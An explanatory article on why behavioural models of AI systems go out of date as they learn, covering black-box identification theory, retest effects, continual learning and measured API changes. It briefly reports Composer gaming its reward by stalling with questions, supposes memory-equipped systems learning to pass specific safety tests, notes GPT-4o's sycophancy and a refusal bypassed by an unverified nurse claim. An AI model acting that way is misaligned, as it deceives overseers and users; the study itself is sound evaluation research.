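# Black-box observation of learning systems: why behavioural models go out of date and how to keep them current

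## What is a behavioural model of a black box, and what counts as a learning system?

A black box is a system that an observer knows only through its inputs and outputs. The observer can supply inputs, record the outputs and look for regularities. Most people who use, test or regulate an AI system are in this position. They can type a request and read the reply, but they cannot see the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the system responds), the developer's hidden instructions, or any notes the system keeps about its users.

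A behavioural model is any description of a system that an observer infers from such records. It can be as simple as a single failure rate or as detailed as a diagram of every condition the system can be in. People build behavioural models to predict what a system will do. A hospital, for example, might use a diagnostic program's errors last month to estimate how often it will err next month. This works well enough while the program stays the same. But many AI systems now change with use, because they store what users tell them or because their developers keep training them on users' reactions, so a description that was accurate in March can be wrong by June.

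### Three models of one assistant

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chat assistant on its website, and an outside observer sends it 400 requests in a series of short conversations. Eighty ask about the dose of a prescription medicine, and the other 320 concern opening hours, deliveries and the like. The assistant refuses 60 requests.

The simplest behavioural model is the refusal rate, 60/400 or 15%. Another 400 requests of the same sort would have given a slightly different count, so the rate has a standard error of √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 11.5% to 18.5%, and more requests would narrow it. But the calculation holds only if the chance of a refusal stayed constant while the requests were being sent, and a larger sample does not keep the estimate accurate if that chance changes afterwards.

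A more detailed model is a function that predicts the response to each input. The observer sorts the record by topic and finds that the assistant refused 56 of the 80 dose questions (70%) and 4 of the 320 others (just over 1%). So the function returns "refuse" for a dose question and "answer" for anything else. It predicts 372 of the 400 responses correctly (93%). Someone who knew only the overall refusal rate would always predict "answer" and be right 85% of the time. A real version would use many features of the text, and the observer would check it on fresh requests.

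The assistant answered the remaining 24 dose questions, and in each of those conversations the user had earlier claimed to be a nurse. No function of the current request alone can capture this, because the assistant refused a question in one conversation and answered the same question, word for word, in another. A state machine with two states can capture it, with each request producing an output and sometimes a move to the other state.

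| Current state | Request | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Dose question | Refuse | Ordinary user |
| Ordinary user | Claim to be a nurse | Answer | Claimed nurse |
| Ordinary user | Anything else | Answer | Ordinary user |
| Claimed nurse | Any request | Answer | Claimed nurse |

Every new conversation starts in the "ordinary user" state. The machine reproduces all but four of the 400 outputs, and those four refusals may be due to chance. The two states, "ordinary user" and "claimed nurse", are a guess about what is hidden inside the assistant, and the observer keeps them because they predict its outputs well.

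### From sealed boxes to benchmarks

By the 1920s, electrical engineers were describing circuits only by their inputs and outputs. The historian Peter Galison traces the popularity of the name "black box" to wartime radar work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where amplifiers and filters sat in black-speckled enclosures. The first broad treatment came from W. Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) devotes a chapter to the black box. An engineer receives a sealed box with input and output terminals and has to deduce what he can about its contents. Sometimes the box was a real device, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight failed and someone had to decide without opening it whether it was worth repairing. Ashby thought a psychologist watching a rat in a maze had much the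 same task.

Ashby's method starts from a protocol, a list of input and output pairs in time order. Everything an observer can know about the box is a re-coding of that list. The observer collects what followed each pair and checks whether the same pair always led to the same result. If it did, the resulting table describes the box. If it did not, the observer can look for a missing variable, as a chemist might trace erratic results to small amounts of chloride. Alternatively, the observer can stop trying to predict single steps and check whether averages stay steady from one long stretch of the record to the next.

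When the missing variable cannot be observed, earlier events can stand in for it. Ashby gives the example of a friend's dog that cringes in a corner when a car passes. The visitor finds this inexplicable until the friend mentions that a car ran the dog over six months ago. Someone who could read the trace the accident left in the dog's brain would not need this history, but everyone else does, and they say that the dog "has memory". The pharmacy observer likewise used a claim from earlier in the conversation in place of a condition that nobody outside could inspect.

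Also in 1956, Edward F. Moore published "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines", about thought experiments on machines with a finite number of states. The experimenter feeds in symbols, reads the outputs, and tries to work out which machine is in the box and what state it is in. Moore and Ashby both found limits to what such experiments can establish. The output of what engineers now call a Moore machine depends only on its current state. The pharmacy table is a Mealy machine, the other standard type, whose output depends on both the state and the input.

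Engineers developed the numerical side of this work as system identification. They apply a varying signal to a system such as a furnace or an aircraft, record the response and fit an equation to the data. For a furnace, the equation might be y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·x(t) + noise, which predicts the next temperature from the present temperature y and the fuel supply x. The fitted numbers a and b describe how the furnace behaves but not how the burner works.

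Testing an AI system today is the same activity with language as the input. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to provoke harmful output, and an audit is a check by an outside party, often using both benchmarks and red-teaming. In each case someone chooses inputs, logs outputs and summarises the log as a behavioural model. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that evaluators test the version a developer is about to release, along with some variants of it, and take the results to describe the system that every user will meet afterwards. The test covers a snapshot, meaning the system's internal state, or a measurement of its behaviour, at one moment.

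### Internal state and the update rule

A system's internal state, z, is everything inside it that affects its next output, including the weights, any stored memories and the current conversation. For an input x, the output y is a random draw from p(y | z, x), the probability of each possible output given that state and input. Pacchiardi and colleagues use this notation, with subscripts on z for the session and the turn within it.

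A frozen system carries nothing over from one interaction to the next, so z is constant and the probabilities depend on x alone. Because y is a draw, a frozen system can still give two different replies to the same question, so seeing two different replies is not evidence of learning. A change in the probabilities would be evidence, but it takes many replies to establish.

In a learning system z keeps changing with experience while the system is in use, so the same input can later get a different output. The process that changes it is the update rule, U:

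z(t+1) = U(z(t), x(t), y(t), r(t))

Here r is feedback from the surroundings, such as a user's complaint or an error message from a program. Each running copy, or instance, of a learning system can have its own history and therefore its own z, so two customers who open the same assistant on the same day may in effect be talking to different systems.

The pharmacy assistant is a learning system in a modest sense, since a claim to be a nurse changes z until the conversation ends. An observer who has the whole conversation so far can instead treat it as a single input, and z is then constant again. This matches Ashby's view that memory is a relation between a system and an observer. The approach no longer works once the relevant experience lies in sessions that the observer never saw.

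### Three levels of learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of learning by the part of z that changes.

In-context learning (level 1) takes place within one conversation. Earlier messages stay in the context window, the text that a model processes when it produces its next output, so they affect later outputs. The weights do not change, and the effect ends with the session. Chat assistants work this way, and so do agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a file editor. A session can hold a lot of experience. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, puts the window of Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro at roughly two million tokens (pieces of words), or about 25 novels.

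Storage-based learning (level 2) adds a store that outlasts the session. The system writes to the store and reads from it later, again with fixed weights. Examples include agents that edit their own files of notes or instructions, and the memory features of ChatGPT and Claude. According to Transformer, Claude's memory is a separate database that the model can consult much as it would an attached file.

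Both levels are widely used in late 2026 and are becoming more capable. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports results from the research group Epoch AI on EBR-bench, a test in which models play a board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially from one playthrough to the next. If their weights stayed fixed, as is normal for released frontier models, the improvement must have come from information they carried over outside the weights.

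Parameter-based learning (level 3) changes the agent's weights or structure in response to what happens in use. For general-purpose assistants, this still seems to be mostly research. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not change its weights. The main obstacle to learning of this kind is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a network had learned. Google's Titans design keeps the core model fixed and attaches a small memory module that adjusts its own weights in response to surprising input. Google's later Nested Learning work combines layers that change quickly with others that change slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was probably just making the model "forget a little bit less". Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), is more hopeful.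 According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and has founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

One commercial product already comes close to the research goal. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor uses live use to train Composer, the AI model in its code editor. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turns the users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, tests the result for regressions, and releases it if the results are good. A full round takes about five hours. With its earlier code-completion model, Tab, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the next data. Composer differs from the research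 goal because its learning is central and gated. Its weights do not adapt separately to each user, and they stay fixed between releases.

Narrower systems are also beginning to use continual learning. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) announced a continual-learning feature in MVTec's commercial machine-vision software in June. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual-learning methods on Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. The methods lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary retraining on the new data or a separate model for each configuration.

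### Three causes of a changed result

Say the observer returns to the pharmacy assistant after three months and finds a refusal rate of 8% where it used to be 15%. It is tempting to conclude that the assistant has learned to refuse less. But a refusal rate is an average over requests:

refusal rate = Σ q(x) · p(refuse | z, x)

where q(x) is the share of requests of type x. The original figure was 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.15, and there is more than one way to get from there to 0.08.

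The assistant may have learned. If its stored notes now lead it to refuse only 35% of dose questions, the overall refusal rate is 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.08. The provider may instead have replaced or edited the system, with a new model version or a reworded hidden instruction, and produced the same numbers without the assistant learning from experience. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions and one-off retraining from continual learning because someone has to decide on each of them. Or the assistant may be unchanged and the inputs different. If dose questions now make up 10% of requests instead of 20%, the rate is 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.0125, which is also about 0.08.

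Changes can also cancel each other out. If the refusal rate for dose questions halves to 35% while their share of all questions doubles to 40%, the overall refusal rate is 14.75%, and the observer would report no change.

Sending the same list of requests each time holds q(x) fixed, which rules out changed inputs as an explanation for changed behaviour. It is harder to tell whether the system learned or the provider edited it. Starting a new conversation clears what the system learned in context, and using a new account clears memory specific to one user. If the change persists after both, the provider may have edited the system, or the system may be learning centrally from all its users. An outsider cannot reset the weights to find out which.

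Both causes are present in every Composer release, since the provider replaces the model with one that has learned from experience. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward function did not penalise it for code it had not written. The rate of edits fell. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the behaviour. An outside observer who logged only how often a request ended in an edit would have recorded a decline caused by learning, then a levelling-off caused by the provider's change to the update rule.

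A system can also influence the inputs it receives. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that people react to a system's outputs when they choose what to send next, and that an agent partly chooses its own inputs, for instance by deciding which tool to call. If the pharmacy's customers hear that claiming to be a nurse works, more of them will claim it, and the refusal rate will fall even though the weights and the provider's instructions have not changed.

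## Why does learning make past observations a poor guide?

When the pharmacy observer sent the first 80 dose questions, the assistant was in some state z0. It refused 56 of them, so the observer estimated a refusal rate of 70%. This record is evidence about p(y | z0, x), but a customer who asks about a dose three months later gets a response from p(y | zt, x), where zt is the assistant's state at that time. If the assistant has learned in the meantime, the observer is using an estimate of one distribution to predict another.

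The error has two sources:

|estimate − p(refuse | zt, x)| ≤ |estimate − p(refuse | z0, x)| + |p(refuse | z0, x) − p(refuse | zt, x)|

The first term on the right is sampling error, which is about 5 percentage points for 80 dose questions and half a point for 8,000. The second term is the distance between the old behaviour and the new, which does not depend on sample size. Suppose learning has halved the refusal rate for dose questions to 35%. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the old estimate is then 35.4 points with 80 observations and 35.0 points with 8,000. The extra data mostly makes the observer more confident in a wrong number, because the 95% interval narrows from 60–80% to 69–71%. Two fresh dose questions would give a smaller expected squared error than any number of old ones.

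The same reasoning applies between users. If two customers' assistants have learned different things, a record of one assistant's behaviour is evidence about the other only to the extent that their states lead to similar behaviour.

When there are more possible outputs than "refuse" and "answer", a common measure of the gap between the old and new distributions is the total variation distance. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each output's old and new probabilities. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no output in common. If the old distribution is used to estimate the probability that an output has some property, the error is at most this distance and can be much smaller. For example, an assistant that learns to write more warmly may change the wording of every reply and still refuse as often as before. A coarse behavioural model, such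 as a refusal rate, can therefore stay accurate after a more detailed one has gone out of date.

### No record rules out a later change

Even a careful observer cannot always predict a change in behaviour from past observations. Suppose one machine answers A to every query, while another, which needs only a counter, answers A to the first n queries and B to every query after that. Whatever the observer asks, both machines produce the same record for the first n queries. Any forecasting method based only on this record must therefore make the same forecast for both, so if it predicts a definite answer to query n+1, it will be wrong about one of them.

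Hedging does not help much. A forecaster who gives answer A a probability of q gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 − q if the machine is constant and q if it switches. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the two cases the wrong answer gets a probability of at least a half. A longer record does not help either, because for every record length n there is a machine that switches just after the record ends.

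This is a version of the problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past, and it applies to any system, whether or not it learns. But an observer can rule out a counter in a frozen system, because nothing carries over between interactions, while an observer of a learning system knows from the start that something does. The switching machine is also fairly realistic, since an assistant that condensed its notes after every hundredth conversation would contain such a counter.

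A forecast therefore needs an assumption about the size, speed or form of the change. For example, the observer might assume that the chance of a refusal moves by at most 0.2 percentage points a day. After 90 days, the observer would widen the 70% estimate by 18 points each way, to 52–88%, and then add the sampling error. But the chance actually fell to 35% in that time, an average of nearly 0.4 points a day, so this range would have missed it. The observer could not have worked out the right limit from the original 400 requests, because they were sent before most of the learning took place. To estimate the speed, the observer needs repeated measurements or knowledge of the update rule.

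### The objection that a learning system is only a larger machine

A computer scientist may object that a learning system is still a fixed machine, just one with a great many states. Its internal state z changes, but the update rule U and the probabilities p(y | z, x) stay the same. An observer who identified the whole machine would have a behavioural model that stayed accurate at least until the provider edited the machine.

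Ashby's view that memory is a relation between system and observer supports this. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* he imagines two people predicting the output of a calculator with a magnetic tape. The one who can see the tape needs no history, while the one who can't has to ask what the operator did ten minutes ago and insists that the machine has memory. Ashby thinks they don't really disagree, because only the first is treating the tape as part of the system.

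The objection is right in principle, but the observer would have to find out a great deal. Heinz von Foerster, in *Essays on Cybernetics* (2003), distinguishes trivial machines from non-trivial ones. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. For example, a machine that adds 2 to every number will still turn 5 into 7 after a million years on a shelf. A non-trivial machine has an inner state that changes with each operation, so its next response depends on its past.

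If a machine with four possible inputs and four possible outputs is trivial, a table with one output for each input describes it fully. There are 4^4 = 256 such tables, and four queries are enough to find the right one. If the machine instead has four internal states, its table needs an entry for each of the 16 combinations of state and input. Each entry specifies one of four outputs and one of four next states, so there are 16 possibilities per entry and 16^16 possible machines, or about 1.8 × 10^19. Some of these machines differ only in how their states are labelled, which doesn't affect behaviour, but treating those as the same machine still leaves more than 10^17.

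Von Foerster recounts that Ashby built such a machine, a small box with four inputs, four outputs and four inner states, and asked his graduate students to figure out how it worked. They were still filling in tables at six the next morning, "pale and green". Ashby then told them there were 10^126 possibilities.

The number 10^126 is far too large for four states. Fischer and Cretu, in the collection *Frictions* (2023), worked backwards from it. A box with two switches and two lamps follows one of 256 tables at any moment, and 256^52 is the power of 256 closest to 10^126. A type of rotary switch common in old telephone exchanges has 52 positions, so they built a replica around one, wired a randomly chosen table to each position, and made the switch advance whenever someone flipped an input. They found the replica as unpredictable as the original, whose contents nobody has made public.

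The replica also suggests that a machine can be easier to identify than the huge number of candidates implies, because each answer eliminates many candidates at once. With four possible outputs, an answer can cut the candidates to about a quarter, so the theoretical minimum for the four-state machine is only around 30 answers. Von Foerster's argument that even a very fast computer would need longer than the age of the universe assumes that it checks the candidates one by one. An observer who knew how the replica worked would have only 52 × 4 = 208 entries to fill in, perhaps an evening's work. The students struggled as much because they didn't know the form of the machine as because there were so many possibilities.

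An AI system with memory is much harder to identify than either box. A single note of 200 characters, using only lower-case letters and spaces, can take 27^200 forms, or about 10^286. No observer will see more than a tiny fraction of these states, so identifying the system state by state is impossible in practice. An observer can often sensibly assume that similar notes lead to similar behaviour, but this is again an assumption about the form of the change, and the old record cannot establish it for notes the system has not yet written.

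### Moore's limits

Moore proved in his 1956 paper on sequential machines that, for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results in that experiment but would behave differently in another. The machine that switches from A to B is a simple case of this general result.

He also showed that this difficulty disappears if the observer knows an upper limit on the number of states and the machine can get from any state to any other. A finite experiment can then identify the machine, apart from differences that no experiment could reveal. Suppose, for example, that a deterministic machine has at most ten states and answers A to the same query ten times in a row. By then it has been through every state that repeating the query can put it in, so it will keep answering A for as long as the observer repeats that query. With a limit of 10^286 states,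 the observer would need 10^286 repetitions for the same guarantee.

Many learning systems don't meet Moore's other condition, that the machine can always return to its earlier states. An experiment on such a system can destroy the information the observer wanted. For example, a box might start in one of three states and accept two questions, either of which leaves it in state 1.

| Starting state | Answer to question a | Answer to question b |
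|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes |

An observer can tell any two of these states apart by asking the right question. But an observer who first asks question a and hears "no" can never learn whether the box began in state 2 or state 3, because it is now in state 1 either way. Asking question b first causes the same problem with states 1 and 2.

A second copy of the box in the same starting state would solve this, since the observer could ask each copy a different question. Testers of ordinary chat models routinely rely on such copies, because every new conversation starts from the same state. But an assistant that has spent months learning from one user may be the only instance in its state. The provider can copy that state, but an outside observer usually cannot.

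Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend something similar for laboratory tests. They want evaluators to let a system learn over many simulated sessions, and to suspend its learning at intervals while they measure its behaviour, so that the measurement doesn't change the system. This requires control over the update rule, so only developers and evaluators they give access to can do it.

### When a test teaches

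Without such a switch, every test request is an input like any other and may change z. Two successive measurements can then differ partly because the first one changed z.

Psychologists have studied this in people as the retest effect, the rise in score that comes from retaking a test or taking an equally difficult version of it. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* cites four meta-analyses of cognitive ability tests, the earliest from 1984, which found that scores rose by 0.23 to 0.42 standard deviations between the first and second test. A gain of 0.4 standard deviations would move a candidate from the 50th percentile to about the 66th.

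Much of the spread in gains depends on whether people see the same questions again. According to the review *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, the mean gain is 0.37 to 0.42 with an identical test and 0.22 to 0.23 with an alternate form. But if the alternate questions differ only on the surface, the gain is often almost as large as with identical ones. Changing only the names and numbers in an AI benchmark's questions may therefore not be enough to refresh it.

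*The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* reports a meta-analysis by Scharfen and colleagues in which scores rose with retesting until the third test and then seemed to level off. *Correction for retest effects across repeated measures of cognitive functioning*, a study of patients after surgery, cites evidence that these gains may last up to seven years, although with frequent testing they may fade after about three months.

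Results from real admissions tests are similar or larger. *Practice effects in medical school entrance testing* found a gain of about two fifths of a standard deviation at the first re-sit of an exam that about 15,000 people take each year in Australia and New Zealand. Part of that gain may not come from having sat the exam before. People who choose to re-sit often had a bad day the first time and would have done better anyway, and many study in between.

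It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI systems. A frozen system has no retest effect. For systems that carry information between attempts, the gains that Epoch AI measured with its board-game test are some direct evidence of the effect. However, models are invited to practise in that test, so the gains show that repeated attempts can raise a score, but not how much a system would learn by accident from an ordinary audit. The effect probably depends on what the update rule keeps. An assistant that stores a question with its own wrong answer may repeat the mistake, but if it also receives the score, it has something to learn from.

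In safety testing, a system with memory might learn to refuse the particular harmful requests it has been tested on. Its score would then improve even though it responded to other people's harmful requests as before. Psychologists deal with practice effects by retesting a control group that has had no training between tests. An evaluator with access to copies of the system could similarly give two of them the same ordinary work, testing one every week and the other only at the end. Any difference between their final scores would be an estimate of how much the system had learned from the weekly tests.

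### Do current safety methods assume a static model?

In the 2025 conference keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (updated in February 2026), Stephanie Chan applies these concerns to AI safety as a whole. Chan writes in the abstract that many existing evaluation and alignment techniques "assume a single static base model".

Chan's two main examples are model cards and alignment by reinforcement learning. Developers publish a model card with each major release, reporting the model's results on benchmarks and in red-teaming. Those results describe the model at release and may not hold once it changes. In alignment by reinforcement learning, a developer uses human or AI feedback to train a model towards desirable behaviour before releasing it. Chan argues that both are too expensive to repeat continually. In one of the talk's hypothetical scenarios, every Fortune 500 company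 has its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

Chan adds that repeating the same evaluations could make matters worse, because models might adapt to them until the evaluations become part of the learning signal. This is the retest problem again, and Chan argues for it but reports no measurements.

The argument that learning makes past observations a poor guide is weakest for learning within a conversation, because a tester can restart from the same state as often as necessary. Evaluators already test some long conversations, but they can cover only a few of those that users will have, and Pacchiardi and colleagues note that abilities and safeguards can deteriorate as a conversation goes on. A model card based mainly on short exchanges is therefore a poor guide to long ones, though the remedy is familiar and consists of running more tests on the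 same frozen weights.

Chan's argument holds in part for systems with stored memories. The weights still contain the results of alignment training, but behaviour now depends on both the weights and the memory store, and tests at release usually cover the weights with an empty store or a few invented ones. Someone who can copy a user's store can test it with the weights, and clearing the store should restore the original behaviour. Testing every combination is difficult because each user may have a different store.

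The argument is strongest where the weights change, because new training can undo earlier training. Chan cites research which found that fine-tuning (further training) on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety training. Someone also trained OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-20b on a small collection of web text, and it went back to behaving like a "base" model, one that has had no alignment training. Both examples involved deliberate, one-off training, which Chan calls weak continual learning. They are good evidence that safety training can wear off, but they do not show how quickly this would happen in a system that learned a little from each day's use.

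Chan overstates the problem of cost. According to Chan's slides, reinforcement learning "cannot be done repeatedly", but Cursor repeats both its training and its regression tests about every five hours. Cursor can do this because all its users share one model. A regression test for a coding product is also a much smaller job than a full safety evaluation. Chan's objection about cost would apply in full if millions of people each had a model with its own changing weights.

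Chan suggests some methods that might still work under continual learning. One is to run classifiers while the system is in use, including probes, which are small programs that detect warning signs in a network's internal activity. These classifiers assess current behaviour, so they don't depend on old test results. But they can become outdated too. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers calibrate monitors on the released version, so a monitor may raise false alarms about things the system has since learned to handle, or miss new kinds of failure. A probe should be less likely to become outdated when the weights are fixed than when they change, because changing the weights can alter the activity that the probe was built to read.

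Chan's other suggestion is metamorphic testing, which checks relations between answers instead of the answers themselves. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night. Even if the laws change between 2025 and 2030, its day and night behaviour should still match. The pharmacy observer could likewise check whether the assistant treats a dose question the same way in English and in Spanish, without knowing its current policy on such questions. The observer can keep using this test as the assistant learns, but has to run it again each time because a pass from last March is no longer reliable. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied such methods to continual learning and expects they would not be enough on their own.

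## How often do AI services in use change without notice?

The largest count of changes so far covers 189 endpoints, the network addresses at which providers serve particular models. Companies that build software on an endpoint usually expect the model behind it to stay the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent each endpoint the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. Over more than four months, they collected 1.7 million responses from ten providers and flagged 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints.

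Some endpoints were tracked for only part of the period. Tracking totalled 42.8 endpoint-years, with an average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate, an endpoint would have a 19% chance of changing within three months of a test and a 58% chance of changing within a year. But the rate differed widely between providers.

| Provider | Changes per year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
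|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

The lack of observed changes in OpenAI's endpoints is informative, because at the average rate they would have changed about six times, and the probability of seeing no change would be only about 0.3%. DeepSeek also had no observed changes, but this is very weak evidence because it rests on roughly a month of observation.

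Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Although the published weights stay fixed, the company hosting the model can compress them to save money, move to different chips or software, or add hidden instructions. The count is high partly because most of the endpoints belonged to companies that host open-weight models, but the rate of change was also higher at those companies. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had 0.3 changes per endpoint per year, while the other seven providers had 1.1 (34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years).

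The true number of changes is probably higher than 37, because Chauvin and colleagues set a high threshold for counting one. They compared each endpoint's latest 24 readings with the 24 before them. A difference counted only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms, equivalent to the tokens' probabilities shifting by a factor of about 2.7 on average. In laboratory tests, the same statistic could detect a single step of fine-tuning, so the count of 37 must leave out many small changes. A change that lasted only a few hours would also tend to average out.

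However, nobody outside the providers knows what happened on those dates. Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier alarms in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm, at Chutes, was probably trivial. The tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the system converts text to tokens. The sample is also limited to services that return probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter did so, and the ten providers do not include Anthropic or Google.

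### Confirmed changes

Two smaller monitoring projects matched an alarm to a known event. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days with a method that needs only the output text. They found lasting changes on eight, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the earlier rate, but with so few changes the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 5, and even a tiny change in the model can alter the replies to the prompts they used. One of the eight changes has a public explanation. According to its changelog, the provider Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to an entirely different 14-billion-weight model on 29 January. Customers who read the changelog had notice, but software that kept using the old name got the new model's answers.

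*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports an alarm in December 2025 at a provider called Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Leshin and colleagues also compared several hosts of the open-weight model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct in November 2025. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, was stable throughout, while nearly every check at DeepInfra raised an alarm. DeepInfra may not have been making changes that often, since a host's behaviour can also vary all the time if it spreads requests over differently configured machines.

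None of these counts measures learning. The monitors sent short, standard prompts with no user history, so anything a system had learned within a conversation or stored about a user could not appear in the record. The changes almost certainly came from providers editing their systems or from the providers' equipment. These changes are good evidence that snapshots go out of date in practice, but an observer cannot use them to estimate how fast a learning system drifts.

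### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Public concern about silent changes goes back to July 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. A year earlier, Chen and colleagues had found significant shifts in a third of the simpler machine-learning services they tested.

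In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the test used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers with no small factors. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. They took this to mean that neither version was testing for factors and that only the default guess had changed.

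Narayanan and Kapoor argued more generally that Chen and colleagues' results were evidence of changed behaviour, not lost ability. A model gets its abilities mainly from pre-training, which takes months and which companies do not repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, happens regularly, and can bring out or suppress abilities the model already has. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same criticism of the coding test. The newer GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running as it stood, and Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

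That October, Chen and colleagues published a revision that addressed much of this. On 500 primes and 500 composites, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what it would score by answering "composite" every time. GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. The March version of GPT-4 had recognised about 70% of the composites, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's result. But the new list included even numbers and multiples of five, so the March version probably recognised the easy composites and guessed at the hard ones.

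Part of the fall came from a change in how GPT-4 handled the instruction to think step by step. The March version wrote out its working in replies averaging 638 characters, which raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version skipped the working and replied in about four characters, so the instruction made almost no difference. In the coding test, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed without cleanup fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. After Chen and colleagues removed the formatting from the answers, the share rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The code had improved, but a program that ran GPT-4's answers directly would have failed far more often.

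Other results also went in both directions. GPT-4 answered 98% of opinion-poll questions in March and about 22% in June, while its score on questions that required combining several facts rose from 1% to 38%. To check for random variation, Chen and colleagues ran each GPT-3.5 version twice on the opinion poll. The two runs differed on 3% of answers for the March version and 7% for the June version, while answers from the March and June versions differed from each other 27% of the time. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

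The criticism therefore refutes the claim that GPT-4 had become less able, but not the evidence that its behaviour changed greatly within three months. For anyone relying on a particular prompt, such a change can have much the same practical effect as a loss of ability. The comparison does not show how often services change without notice, because OpenAI had labelled the March and June models as different versions. The provider also made these changes itself, and nothing in the study suggests that GPT-4 had been learning while in use.

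### What providers have explained

Outside monitoring rarely shows why a service changed. Companies sometimes explain a change, but mostly when it has gone badly enough for users to demand an answer, so their explanations can't be used to estimate how often changes occur.

| Service and start date | What changed | In effect for | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, 5 August 2025 | Some requests went to the wrong servers | 30 days until the first fix; up to 42 on Anthropic's own service | User complaints; investigation from late August |
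| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 24 April 2025 | New training made the model sycophantic | 4 days before rollback began | User feedback and internal monitoring |
| Grok on X, 14 May 2025 | Someone altered the hidden instructions | A few hours | Public replies on X |
| Grok on X, 7 July 2025 | An update brought back old instructions | 16 hours | Public replies on X |
| Claude Code, 4 March 2026 | Lower default reasoning effort | 34 days | Announced in the product; user complaints |
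| Claude Code, 26 March 2026 | A bug deleted earlier reasoning | 15 days | User complaints |
| Claude Code, 16 April 2026 | A new instruction to be brief | 4 days | Wider tests during the investigation |

More visible changes tended to be shorter-lived. Grok, xAI's chatbot, posts its replies in public, and people noticed within hours when it became offensive. When answers in private conversations get slightly worse, it is much harder for users to tell whether the service has changed or they just had bad luck.

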